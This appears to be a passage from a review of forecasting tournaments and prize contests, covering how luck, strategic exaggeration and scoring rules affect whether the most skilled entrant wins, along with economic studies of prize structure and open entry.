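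*Analysis of the Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Van der Eng, 2025), an earlier Delft thesis, found that accurate forecasters do better when the true probabilities are near 0 or 1 and worse when they are near 0.5. This is because the outcome of a nearly certain event usually rewards the same forecasts as scoring against the true probability would. But an organiser can't just fill a tournament with near-certainties, because they would teach the sponsor little and most entrants would give similar answers. Van der Eng also tried other scoring rules. The log score was among the best, but none of them removed the paradox.

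### How far the assumptions hold

The more serious of Aldous's two main doubts about his own model is that it treats errors as independent across entrants and questions. Real forecasters see much of the same evidence. If a company announces a release date for an AI model and is going to miss it, most forecasters will probably be too confident that the release will happen on time.

Shared errors can help the best forecaster a lot. If, in the all-50% case, everyone errs in the same direction on each question and entrants differ only in how far, no one can win by erring toward the outcome more often than the others. The smallest error then gives the best score unless more than half of the errors happen to be toward the outcome. The most accurate entrant would therefore win about half of all tournaments, instead of none, and the winner's error would rarely exceed 0.1.

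This only works if the best forecasters avoid the shared error. If the evidence misleads them as much as everyone else, the error affects all the forecasts alike and mostly cancels when the organiser compares scores. The remaining differences come from individual errors, and the entrants with the smallest ones are again too similar to one another to benefit from luck. So the independence assumption probably exaggerates the paradox, but how much depends on why people are wrong.

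The other doubt is that no entrant in the model tends to forecast too high or too low overall. Aldous argued that if everyone overestimated probabilities, the most accurate entrant would have a comparatively large chance of winning, because everybody else would lose points by overestimating whenever fewer events happened than expected. He also simulated a field in which half the entrants overestimated and half underestimated. With errors from 0 to 0.3, an entrant near the top in accuracy was likely to win if about as many events happened as the true probabilities implied. Otherwise, a lucky biased entrant could win. With errors from 0.15 to 0.45, the results resembled the original model's.

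The assumption of no general bias may be roughly right for experienced forecasters. Aldous and Bruss point out that someone who finds that only 15% of the events they rated at 20% happened can start saying 15% instead. This corrects a habit of overestimating but not a mistaken belief about one company's plans, so the larger doubt about independence remains.

Aldous also chose an even spread of ability for simplicity, and real fields may well have a few excellent forecasters and a crowd of poor ones. That would help the best entrant only if the crowd were very poor. In the all-50% case, a perfect forecaster facing 299 rivals who all have an error of 0.1 would practically never finish first, just as with Aldous's even spread. The perfect forecaster would win about one tournament in six if the rivals' errors were 0.25, and about three in four if they were 0.3.

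The exact distribution of the errors seems to matter less. When Aldous let the size of each error vary continuously instead of fixing it, he found an even stronger effect, while van der Eng found that such a change made no difference. Real tournaments also let people update their forecasts, which Aldous's model leaves out. Updating may help accurate entrants, because many probabilities move towards 0 or 1 as the deadline approaches. Aldous also notes that some top performers in real tournaments have stayed accurate in later years, which would be surprising if luck had decided nearly everything.

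### Two World Cup tournaments

Real forecasts from football tournaments provide a check on these simulations. MacKay's rule is that over 100 questions, a gap of about 0.02 in average Brier score begins to look like skill. This gives reason to doubt that his own World Cup win and most of his department's ranking reflected skill. Less than 0.1 points separated the top 15 to 20 entrants, and he thought each one's rank was uncertain by three to five places either way.

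MacKay's rule is sound for comparing two entrants chosen beforehand, but not for comparing a winner, selected from a large field because of the score, with someone further down. In the all-50% case with 300 entrants, Aldous expects a winning score of around 23, against the perfect forecaster's 25. That gap of 0.02 per question is exactly where evidence for skill begins under MacKay's rule, yet the entrant who is ahead is the worse forecaster. MacKay himself compares first place with second, where the gap in a large field is usually much smaller, so an organiser following the rule would correctly be cautious.

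*What If the Forecaster Knew?* (Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a public contest on the 64 matches of the 2018 World Cup. Of 511 registered participants, 57 gave probabilities for every match, and a statistical model won. To estimate how often the model would win if its probabilities were exactly right, the researchers treated its forecasts as the truth, simulated the match results 100,000 times, and scored the 57 actual sets of forecasts against each simulated World Cup. Unlike Aldous, they didn't have to assume that people's errors were independent, because the real forecasts already included any mistakes people shared.

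The model came first in only 28% of the simulated contests. The researchers then did the same for the next three in the ranking:

| Whose forecasts are exactly right | Chance of winning | Average place out of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual winner | 28% | 4.7 |
| Second | 37% | 4.3 |
| Third | 6% | 5.8 |
| Fourth | 9% | 5.6 |

These chances are much better than the 2% a lottery would give. They are also much better than the zero in Aldous's main simulation, although part of that difference must come from the smaller field. But a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right for every match would still usually have lost. The third-placed entry, an average of betting odds, did worst in this test, probably because many other forecasts were close to it and one of them nearly always scored slightly better by luck.

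To find how many matches would be enough, Inácio and colleagues simulated longer contests by drawing repeatedly from the original 64 matches. The actual winner needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of finishing first when its probabilities were right, and the average of betting odds needed about 1,024. They doubted that people would be willing to make hundreds of forecasts, so they thought such fine comparisons were practical only for computer models. AI forecasting bots can easily answer that many questions, so finding the best bot is more realistic than finding the best human forecaster.

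### Replacing the outcomes with a less noisy target

Since the paradox comes from random outcomes, an organiser might score entrants against something less random. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, propose using the other entrants' forecasts. For each entrant and question, their method finds the combination of the other entrants' forecasts that best matches the outcomes of the remaining questions. It then scores the entrant by the squared distance between their forecast and the combined one. A simple average of the most accurate entrants' forecasts may be enough.

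Suppose an event has a true probability of 5%, one forecaster says 6%, and the event happens. Ordinary scoring penalizes this forecaster 0.88 points, even though the forecast was off by only one percentage point. If the combined forecast is 4%, the penalty under the new method is 0.0004. On real forecasting data, Srinivasan and colleagues found that their scores predicted performance on held-out questions better than ordinary scores did. De Vries (2026), in *The randomness in prediction tournaments*, a third Delft thesis, simulated the method alongside two others that pick winners partly by lottery. The new method chose the most accurate forecaster more often than either lottery method in every setting.

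The theory behind the method assumes that entrants' forecasts are independent given the true probability, an assumption Aldous trusts less than any other in his model. If it holds, other entrants' errors cancel out and their combined forecast is close to the truth. But the combined forecast will include any mistake that most entrants share, so a forecaster who alone noticed that a release was going to be delayed would lose points for correctly predicting the delay.

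## Game theory: how scoring rules and winner-take-all prizes change what entrants submit

In the simulations, every forecaster stated the probability they believed. A real entrant can often improve their chance of finishing first by stating a different probability, even under a proper scoring rule.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance of happening. She expects her only rival to say 90%, and whoever gets the better Brier score takes the whole prize. These are her prospects, judged by her own belief:

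| She says | Expected Brier score | She wins if the event | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.160 | doesn't happen | 20% |
| 89% | 0.168 | doesn't happen | 20% |
| 91% | 0.172 | happens | 80% |
| 100% | 0.200 | happens | 80% |

The entrant gets her best expected score by submitting her honest forecast, because the scoring rule is proper. But that forecast is further from 100% than her rival's, so she beats him only if the event doesn't happen. If she submits 91% instead, she worsens her expected score by 0.012 but quadruples her chance of winning.

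The proof that the Brier score is proper was about her average score. When only first place wins a prize, the margin of victory doesn't matter, so she should accept a worse average score in exchange for being ahead more often. Her rival can reason the same way and say 92%. If each keeps going higher than the other, both end up saying 100% and the organiser has to toss a coin, having learned nothing about the event or about which of them is the better forecaster.

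Exaggeration also helps an entrant whose forecast falls between those of their rivals. Frongillo and colleagues imagine an event with a true probability of 50%, which Alice puts at 50%, Bob at 90% and Charlie at 10%. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she can't win, because Bob is closer if the event happens and Charlie is closer if it doesn't. If she says 0% or 100% instead, she wins half the time.

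The same trick works over many questions. In den Rooijen's run of Aldous's tournament, the perfect forecaster never won, but could have won 0.9% of the time by tossing a coin on each question to decide whether to move the forecast 10 points up or down.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) analyses two forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about beating each other. Such forecasters typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. This can make a well-calibrated contestant look overconfident to an employer who studies their forecasts before hiring them. A reader who knows how much a forecaster cares about winning can correct for the exaggeration, but a contest organiser will rarely know this.

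### How much exaggeration changes who wins

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how two strategic forecasters would compete on a single question. One knows the true probability, which is equally likely to be *p* or 1 − *p*. The other knows only that these two values are equally likely, and so believes 50%. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the informed forecaster reports 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to the true probability, and the uninformed one picks between 0% and 100% at random. If the true probability is 30% or 70%, the informed forecaster wins 60% of the time. The informed forecaster would win 70% of the time if both reported their beliefs honestly, so strategic play makes this contest worse at picking the better forecaster.

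In at least one well-documented case, a winner deliberately chose his forecasts to place well rather than to give his best estimates. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest for predicting American college basketball on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, against a field of several hundred. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) quote his account in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. He modelled each team's chance of winning each game, modelled what his competitors would submit, and then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. They point out that the organiser then receives forecasts that are not the entrant's best estimates, and that the entrant spends effort predicting rivals' submissions instead of the events.

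Exaggerated forecasts may harm a buyer less than one would expect. Witkowski and colleagues describe a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Simple averages tend to be too cautious, and exaggeration partly corrects this. But an organiser can make the same correction by collecting honest forecasts and pushing their average towards 0% or 100%.

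### Long shots in other kinds of contest

The same incentive exists wherever entrants can choose between steady work and a gamble. Suppose in a red-teaming challenge, careful work gives the one strong entrant 60 breaks and every weak entrant 50. Anyone can instead spend the whole contest on a long shot, which gives a weak entrant 70 breaks one time in ten and 40 otherwise, for a lower average of 43. But weak entrants never win with careful work, so they should all gamble.

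A strong entrant who plays it safe wins 90% of the time against one weak entrant who gambles on a long shot, 35% of the time against ten, and 0.5% against 50. Against 50, the strong entrant should gamble too. If the strong entrant's long shot succeeds one time in five, gambling raises the chance of winning to about 4%.

Hvide and Kristiansen (2003), in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, studied contests in which entrants choose how much risk to take instead of how hard to work. They showed that an organiser may pick better winners by limiting the number of contestants or their quality. Restricting quality can help because a stronger field can push good entrants into gambling. If ten entrants could each count on 60 breaks from careful work, each would have one chance in ten of winning, while the first to try the long shot would have one chance in five.

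*Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) likewise argues that large prizes and low odds of winning encourage competitors, particularly weaker ones, to take risks, which adds noise to the selection. The earlier calculation that a larger field of equally good people produces a more skilled winner assumed a fixed amount of luck. If entrants can increase the role of luck by taking risks, a larger field gives them more reason to do so, and the benefit may disappear.

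### A lottery that makes honesty pay

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly better than the alternatives. If the rivals' forecasts are held fixed, an entrant's forecasts either win or lose under each possible outcome of the events, so there are only finitely many patterns of winning and losing. Because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, two entrants with different beliefs must sometimes win in exactly the same cases when they report honestly. Either could then submit the other's forecasts without changing their chance of winning.

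They therefore choose the winner partly by chance, in a mechanism called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting). For a single event and *n* forecasters, let *R* be 1 minus a forecaster's Brier score, so that it runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better. The chance that a forecaster wins is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (their own *R* − the average *R* of the others).

Each of the *n* forecasters starts with an equal chance of winning, which then rises or falls according to the difference between their score and the others' scores. The adjustments add up to zero, and none is larger than 1/*n*, so the chances are never negative and always total 1. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) had used the same difference to set cash payments. Dividing each score by the total of all the scores would give forecasters an incentive to shade their forecasts towards the less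 likely outcome, because the total differs between outcomes.

A forecaster can't affect other people's scores, so the only part of the formula she controls is her own *R*, and honesty maximises its expected value. This holds even if she thinks her rival is better informed. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because there is only one prize and she either gets it or doesn't. In the example at the start of this section, an honest forecast of 80% gives her a 50.5% chance under the lottery. The lie that quadrupled her chances before now slightly reduces them, since saying 91% would give her a 49.9% chance and saying 100% would give her 48.5%.

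With many events, the organiser runs a separate lottery on each one and gives the winner a point. The forecaster with the most points takes the prize. A forecaster who believes the events are independent can treat each one separately. An extra point can only help her finish first, so she should maximise her chance of winning each point by giving her honest forecast every time.

Several questions about the same product launch would violate the independence assumption. For that case, Witkowski and colleagues have another version, which draws one event at random and uses that event's lottery to award the whole prize. With this version, honest forecasts are optimal however the events are related, but no entrant's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so a perfect forecaster in a contest with 300 entrants would win less than 1% of the time.

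### The price in extra questions

Awarding points by lottery wastes most of the information in the scores. Frongillo and colleagues illustrate this with one perfect forecaster and *n* − 1 terrible ones, who are certain of the wrong answer on every event. The ordinary rule would identify the perfect forecaster after one event. Under ELF, she gets each point with probability 2/*n*, while each terrible forecaster gets it with probability just under 1/*n*.

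With 300 entrants and 300 events, the one good forecaster can expect two points. Each of the 299 terrible forecasters can expect only one, but the luckiest of them will usually have four or five. For the good forecaster to win reliably, the average number of points per entrant must be high enough that the luckiest of *n* entrants doesn't get twice the average. That average must grow with log *n*. Since the organiser awards one point per event, shared among *n* entrants, the number of events must grow with *n* log *n*. Under the ordinary rule with honest entrants, it needs to grow only with log *n*.

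Frongillo and colleagues proposed a compromise. The organiser adds up the scores as usual, then draws the winner at random, with each entrant's chance proportional to

*e*^(*η* × total score),

where a higher total is better and *η* is a small number that the organiser chooses. This is a standard machine-learning algorithm called Multiplicative Weights. If *η* is very large, the highest score practically always wins, as under the ordinary rule. If it is tiny, the contest is nearly an equal lottery.

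A small *η* keeps entrants almost honest because no single question can change anyone's chances by much. For such small changes, the chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with the score, so entrants maximise their chance of winning by nearly maximising their expected score. Frongillo and colleagues proved that for *η* below 0.25, any forecast more than 4*η* from the forecaster's belief is worse than some other forecast, whatever the rivals do. With *η* at 0.0025, entrants have no reason to submit a forecast more than one percentage point from what they believe.

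The table gives the number of events that, according to their proofs, is enough for a 95% chance of picking a forecaster whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

| Method | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule, if everyone is honest | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| ELF | 440,000 | 5.6 million |
| Multiplicative Weights | 166,000 | 212,000 |

These are again guarantees for the hardest cases. The compromise keeps the slow growth with the number of entrants but introduces a constant factor of about 100.

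That factor rules out the method for most contests between people. Suppose a forecaster leads her only rival by 0.1 per question, which is a very large gap. With *η* at 0.0025, her chance of winning is 50.6% after 100 questions and reaches 92% only after 10,000. The organiser could give her a 95% chance after 100 questions by raising *η* to about 0.3, but the proof would then no longer guarantee any honesty. The method is more realistic for contests between programs, which can answer many thousands of test cases.

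Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used either method. They attribute this partly to the methods' randomness, since organisers want the same forecasts to produce the same winner.

### When entrants are nearly honest anyway

Monroe and colleagues show that honesty is not always the best strategy, even in a contest with many questions, and that the best forecaster may have a reason to be too cautious. Their result contradicts Aldous, who wrote that honesty is best in the long run, and many organisers, who assume that exaggeration stops helping once a contest has enough questions.

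In the earlier example of the informed and uninformed forecasters, each question has a true probability of 30% or 70%. If the uninformed forecaster says 50% on every question, the informed one wins a 20-question contest 83% of the time by being honest. If she moves halfway towards her rival and says 40% or 60%, she wins 92% of the time. Her expected score gets worse, but her score varies less, so an unlucky run of outcomes is less likely to put her behind. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a basketball team running down the clock when it is ahead.

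They proved that an informed forecaster with a big enough advantage gains by hedging like this however many questions there are, so a contest of that kind has no equilibrium in which everyone is close to honest. The gain becomes very small with many questions. Over 100 questions, hedging raises her chance of winning from 98% to 99.9%. Unlike in the single-question case, dishonesty here makes the best forecaster more likely to win. This matters little to an organiser who only wants to pick the right person, but one who wants to use her forecasts would get 60% when the true probability is 70%.

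The same paper proves that two contestants will be nearly honest under the ordinary rule if each thinks their chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80% whatever they submit, and if the difference between their total scores is uncertain enough. A small change in one forecast then changes a contestant's chance of winning almost in proportion to its effect on their expected score, as it does under Multiplicative Weights. The uncertainty comes from the events and the rival, so the organiser doesn't have to add any. The limit on dishonesty shrinks with the fourth root of the number of events, so having 16 times as many events halves it.

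These conditions are hard to meet. The proof requires the difference between the totals to have a standard deviation of at least 4 points. By MacKay's limit, two forecasters who typically differ by 10 percentage points would need around 1,600 questions to reach that. They would also have to be very close in skill, because over so many questions even a modest difference in skill would decide the winner.

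Monroe and colleagues haven't proved anything similar for more than two entrants, and they expect less honesty in larger fields. Each good forecaster then has to beat the highest score among all the others, which is likely to be better than any one rival's, so even the leaders have a reason to exaggerate. They still conjecture that, in some equilibrium, the ordinary rule picks one of the best forecasters with about as many events as it would need if everyone were honest. One of their suggestions, which is very easy to adopt, is to show less on the public leaderboard, because people distort their forecasts most when they know they are far ahead or far behind.

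### Scoring entrants against their best peers

WOMAC, Srinivasan and colleagues' method, is deterministic and scores entrants against a combination of other entrants' forecasts instead of the raw outcomes. Their argument for it starts from an ideal contest in which the organiser knows every true probability and scores entrants against those. They proved that honesty is an equilibrium in this contest if entrants' errors are independent and meet a symmetry condition. Entrants no longer gain by misreporting their beliefs, because there is no random outcome to gamble on. They also proved, under similar assumptions, that the best entrant is more likely to win when the organiser scores against a less noisy estimate of the truth.

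Neither proof covers WOMAC itself, which has to estimate the truth from the entrants' own forecasts. The preferred version does this with a simple average of forecasts from the most accurate few per cent of a forecaster's peers.

They tested this version on two sets of old forecasts. One came from the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest, where 1,683 people had answered all 50 questions. The other came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by an American intelligence research agency, and covered 304 fairly active forecasters and 58 questions. The researchers drew between 5 and 40 questions at random, scored everyone on them by both methods, and checked how well each score predicted ordinary Brier scores on 10 other questions. They repeated this 150 times for each number of questions.

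The WOMAC scores did better on both datasets, though the improvement was smaller in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In the Astral Codex Ten data, the improvement shrank as the number of questions grew, as expected, because luck in the outcomes averages out over many questions anyway. Averaging roughly the top 5% of peers worked best, but the exact cutoff made little difference, and nor did the number of forecasters matter much, from 100 up to the full 1,683.

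This is good evidence that the method reduces luck when there are few questions. But the test measured the correlation across the whole field, which can improve because the scores better separate mediocre forecasters from bad ones. The test didn't directly measure how often the best forecaster would have come first.

Old data also can't show what people would do if they knew about the new rule, as Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge, because everyone in both datasets was trying to predict the outcomes. Under WOMAC, a forecaster with private information could gain by submitting what she expected her most accurate peers to say, if she thought they didn't have that information. Srinivasan and colleagues consider such gaming unlikely, because the method selects peers for accuracy and an honest forecaster should expect to agree with them. But a forecaster who alone knows of a delayed release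 has no reason to expect their forecasts to agree with hers.

### Paying by score instead of rank

An organiser can also weaken the incentive to exaggerate by changing the prizes. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, object to what they call discrete prizes, which go to everyone above some rank and nobody below it. A forecaster who wants to finish in the top three has a different aim from one who wants to be accurate. Titles create the same problem. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting platform, drew its "superforecasters" from the top 2% of its users, so someone who wants that title for their career has a reason to gamble for it.

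In one simulation, a perfect forecaster competed against 30 others on five questions with numerical answers. When honest, this forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time, not much more than the roughly 10% a lottery would give. Distorting the forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These are the best results among many distortions tried, each simulated 5,000 times, so luck has probably inflated them slightly. Once the contest had about ten questions, the gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller.

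In a forum post on the same problems, Sempere and Lawsen suggest giving out lottery tickets according to score. They admit it is hard to decide how steeply the number of tickets should rise with score. If it rises too gently, people have little reason to work on their forecasts, but if it rises too steeply, only the top scores matter and the original problem returns. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, replied that the company had tried such lotteries and found them somewhat helpful.

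Metaculus divides the prize money without a lottery. Sylvain announced the rule in early 2024 in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*. On each question, a forecaster gets a peer score based on the difference between their log score and the average log score of the other forecasters. The peer score is positive for someone who beats that average and zero for someone who doesn't answer. Metaculus adds up each forecaster's peer scores and pays everyone with a positive total in proportion to the square of that total.

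In Sylvain's example, three of the five forecasters have positive totals of 1,200, 600 and 300. They get $762, $190 and $48 from a $1,000 pool, and the other two get nothing. The forecaster with 600 is just as good as the one with 1,200 but joined halfway through, so she wins only a quarter as much. Under the old system, one person sometimes won more than 90% of the pool, which discouraged anyone who fell behind early. Metaculus applied the new rule to past tournaments and found that the top forecaster would have won less on average, while the top ten together would have won more.

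When payouts scale with scores, luck has much less effect on how much each entrant wins. Two forecasters with totals of 1,200 and 1,190 get almost the same amount, whereas under winner-take-all one of them would get everything because of a meaningless 10-point difference.

Sylvain advises forecasters to state their honest belief to maximise their total score. That is correct, but the prize depends on the square of the total, and the expected square of a total *T* is

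(expected *T*)² + the variance of *T*.

Because the payout is squared, extra variance raises a forecaster's expected prize, by an amount that depends on her current total. Suppose one question is left, she believes 80%, everyone else says 70%, and her share of the pool is small enough that her own result hardly changes its division. If her total is 1,200, her best forecast is 81%. If it is 300, her best forecast is between 84% and 85%, which raises her expected prize by less than 1% over an honest forecast. If it is only 100, her best forecast is as close to certainty as the platform allows. Saying 99% would raise her expected prize by about 32%, because a wrong answer can't take her below zero. The squared payout therefore keeps the leaders nearly honest, and the forecasters with a reason to gamble are those with low totals.

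Some scoring rules distort what people submit even when they care only about their score, not their rank. If a platform uses the average Brier score, people benefit from skipping hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average of 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. Adding up relative scores removes this problem but encourages people to copy the crowd on questions they know nothing about, since the crowd's average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average.

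They also found that the scoring rule on several platforms, including Good Judgment Open, was not proper. It multiplied a forecaster's score by the share of the question's lifetime during which they had a forecast in place, and it treated a question that closed early as having run its full lifetime. If an event had a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise wouldn't happen all year, a forecaster got the best expected score by starting at 74%, because the first forecast determined the whole score if the event happened but only two weeks of the year's score if it didn't.

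Any contest that rewards people for beating one another gives them a reason to withhold what they know. Sempere and Lawsen describe a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, whose organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant after the first round drew few comments. One of the platform's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising that it was better not to share.

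## Economic studies of prizes, entry and contest format

The game theory discussed so far concerns what entrants submit and how much risk they take, whereas economists have mostly studied how hard people work for a prize. They judge a contest by total effort, the quality of the best entry, or how often the most able entrant wins, and a design that improves one of these can worsen another.

### Paying by rank when output is noisy

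Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked when a firm should pay people by rank instead of by output. In their basic model, two workers each produce *μ* + *ε*, where *μ* is effort and *ε* is luck, and the employer sees only the sum. (In the paper, *μ* is an investment in skill over a career, but the algebra is the same for effort in one contest.) The better result earns *W*₁ and the worse one *W*₂. Both workers have the same costs, care about their average income but not about risk, and choose their effort without knowing the other's choice. Each then works until

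*C*′(*μ*) = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) *g*(0).

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, *g*(0) is the probability density at zero of the difference between the two workers' luck. It measures how often luck would leave them almost tied, which is the only time a little more effort changes who wins.

If luck is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, *g*(0) is about 0.28/*σ*. Doubling *σ* therefore halves the reward for extra effort, and the employer has to double the gap between the prizes to restore it. Raising both prizes by the same amount makes people more willing to enter but not to work harder. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) shows that for other distributions, a higher variance doesn't always reduce effort, but luck that is more spread out in a stricter sense does.

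Too little luck is also a problem. In Lazear and Rosen's model, if the harder worker always won, each contestant would try to slightly outwork the other until winning was no longer worth the effort, so there would be no stable solution in which each settles on one level of effort. They conclude that "contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor."

With enough luck and the right gap between prizes, the contest produces exactly as much effort as paying for each unit of output, so the employer gets the right amount of work. But the two workers are identical, so they make the same effort, each wins half the time, and winning is not evidence of greater skill.

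Paying by rank has an advantage when a shared shock affects everyone's output. If the models in a red-teaming challenge are unusually hard to break, all the break counts fall, but the ranking may stay the same. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1983) shows that for workers who dislike risk, rank-based pay beats individual contracts if shared shocks vary widely enough, but individual contracts are better if there are no shared shocks.

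Lazear and Rosen found that workers who know their own ability won't sort themselves into a strong league and a weak one. Competition between employers makes each league's prizes match the value of what its members produce, so the winner's and loser's prizes are both higher in the strong league. A weak worker who joins it wins less often but is still better off. If strong and weak workers then meet at random, one group usually works too much and the other too little. Employers can avoid this by using past performance to decide who enters which league, or, if everyone's ability is known, by giving weaker workers a head start. A head start encourages effort by making the contest close, but that also makes the result nearly useless for identifying the most able person.

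### One prize or several

The statistician Francis Galton asked in 1902 how to divide £100 between a first and a second prize, and proposed a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, call his answer somewhat arbitrary because he never stated the organiser's goal. They assume the goal is to maximise total effort.

In their model, contestants don't care about risk, and each knows their own ability but only the distribution of the others'. Luck plays no part, so whoever makes the greatest effort wins. Effort *x* costs a contestant *cγ*(*x*), where *γ* is the same for everyone and a lower *c* means higher ability. If each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last, or less, the organiser should put all the money into one prize. If each extra unit costs more than the last, a second prize may help. It does so exactly when

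∫ (*B*(*c*) − *A*(*c*)) *h*′(*A*(*c*)) *F*′(*c*) d*c* > 0,

where the integral covers all types of contestant and *F* is the distribution of *c*. *A*(*c*) and *B*(*c*) are the incentives that each unit of first-prize and second-prize money gives a contestant of type *c*. The function *h*, the inverse of *γ*, converts incentives into effort.

Moving money from the first prize to the second discourages the strongest contestants, who now lose less by coming second, and encourages weaker ones, who have little hope of coming first. When each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, weaker contestants respond more strongly, because they are doing less and their next unit is easier. Moldovanu and Sela illustrate this with the economist Avinash Dixit, who used to give $20 to the student who clapped longest at the end of his game theory course. They report that clapping gets much more painful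 the longer it goes on, so they recommend several prizes.

In their worked example, three contestants have values of *c* spread evenly between ½ and 1, and effort *x* costs *cx*². Total effort is highest when first place gets 63% of the money and second place gets 37%. Their formulas imply that this split produces only about 4% more total effort than a single prize and lowers the highest of the three efforts by about 12% on average. In this example, splitting the money therefore suits an organiser who wants many people to practise red-teaming, but not one who needs a single excellent interpretability method. The ablest contestant wins either way, because the example has no luck and effort rises with ability.

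### The dispute over open entry

A larger field gives each entrant a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to work. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, modelled a sponsor who can't observe research effort or prove in court how good the results are, and so promises a fixed prize for the best innovation. In his model, each researcher does less as the number of contestants grows, so the sponsor does better by limiting entry. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) reports that the ideal number of contestants in Fullerton and McAfee's 1999 model is two.

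Terwiesch and Xu argued in 2008 that the sponsor of an innovation contest usually wants one very good solution, not a high average. Adding entrants can reduce the effort each one makes, but it also gives the sponsor more attempts. If solutions vary widely, the gain from more attempts can outweigh the loss of effort.

Extending Lazear and Rosen's model to *n* equally able entrants and a single prize shows how both sides can be right. The quality of an entry is effort plus luck. If luck is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, the reward for extra effort is the prize times *e*/(*nσ*), where *e* is the average maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The table assumes a prize of 5 and a cost of *μ*²/2 for effort *μ*.

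| Entrants | Effort of each entrant, *σ* = 1 | Best entry, *σ* = 1 | Best entry, *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.97 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 2.32 | 2.70 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 2.33 | 3.97 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 2.63 | 5.08 |

With the smaller amount of luck, going from 4 entrants to 20 barely improves the best entry, because entrants try less hard and this cancels the benefit of 16 more attempts. With twice as much luck, the same increase in entrants improves the best entry by nearly half.

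All the entrants here are equally able, so a larger field improves the best entry only through its author's greater luck. A company buying findings benefits from that luck, but an employer hiring the author does not.

Later theory has made the effect of more entrants on effort less clear. Korpeoglu (2015) points out that a larger field also has a better runner-up, so an entrant has to do more to win. He concludes that open entry is best more often than earlier work suggested. In the table, total effort rises with the number of entrants even though each one does less. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov) shows that total effort can fall as entrants are added when luck has heavy tails.

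### A test on software contests

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani tested the two effects on data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Several hundred people typically entered each of its roughly weekly algorithm contests. TopCoder divided them into "rooms" of at most 20, gave every room in a division the same three problems and 75 minutes, and scored the programs automatically. People competed mainly for first place in their own room. The study covers 645 problems from elite-division contests held between 2001 and 2007. Each of its 9,661 observations is for one problem in one room.

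Almost all rooms (99%) had between 15 and 20 people, and the number varied for reasons that had little to do with the contest. TopCoder couldn't always divide the entrants evenly, and some people registered but didn't turn up, without having seen the problems or their rivals. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms that had different numbers of people but worked on the same problem, after adjusting for the skill ratings of the people in them.

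They also expected the effect to depend on the problem's uncertainty, which they measured by the number of fields of knowledge it drew on. About half the problems belonged to one field and had a standard approach. In one of these, contestants had to calculate how far a stack of playing cards could reach over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submitted answers were correct. A problem about basketball strategy combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it produced a working solution.

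The table gives the estimated change in score for each additional competitor.

| Problems | Average score in the room | Best score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| One field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The average score in a room was about 283 points, so going from 15 competitors to 20 lowered it by roughly 8%. The fall of 0.9 in the best score is too small to distinguish from zero. This pattern is consistent with extra rivals reducing everyone's effort but also adding chances of an exceptional result. Everyone had the same 75 minutes, so effort here means concentration, which Boudreau and colleagues inferred from scores rather than measured directly.

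The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant for both average and best scores. The gain of 2.2 points on problems from several fields has a standard error of about 1.9, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors, so the true effect could well be zero. The study is therefore good evidence that extra rivals do less harm when the problem is uncertain, but weaker evidence that they improve the best result. The range of 15 to 20 competitors is narrow, although adding other TopCoder contests with smaller and larger rooms gave almost the same estimate for average scores.

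These results concern effort and best output. Boudreau and colleagues also ran a check on their measure of uncertainty that bears on identifying the most skilled entrant. The chance that the highest-rated person in a room won fell by 7% for each additional field a problem drew on, although this was not statistically significant. If the effect is real, open entry improves the best result most on the problems where winning is the weakest evidence of skill. A contest for a new interpretability method probably resembles these problems, so its sponsor has a better reason to admit everyone than to hire the winner.

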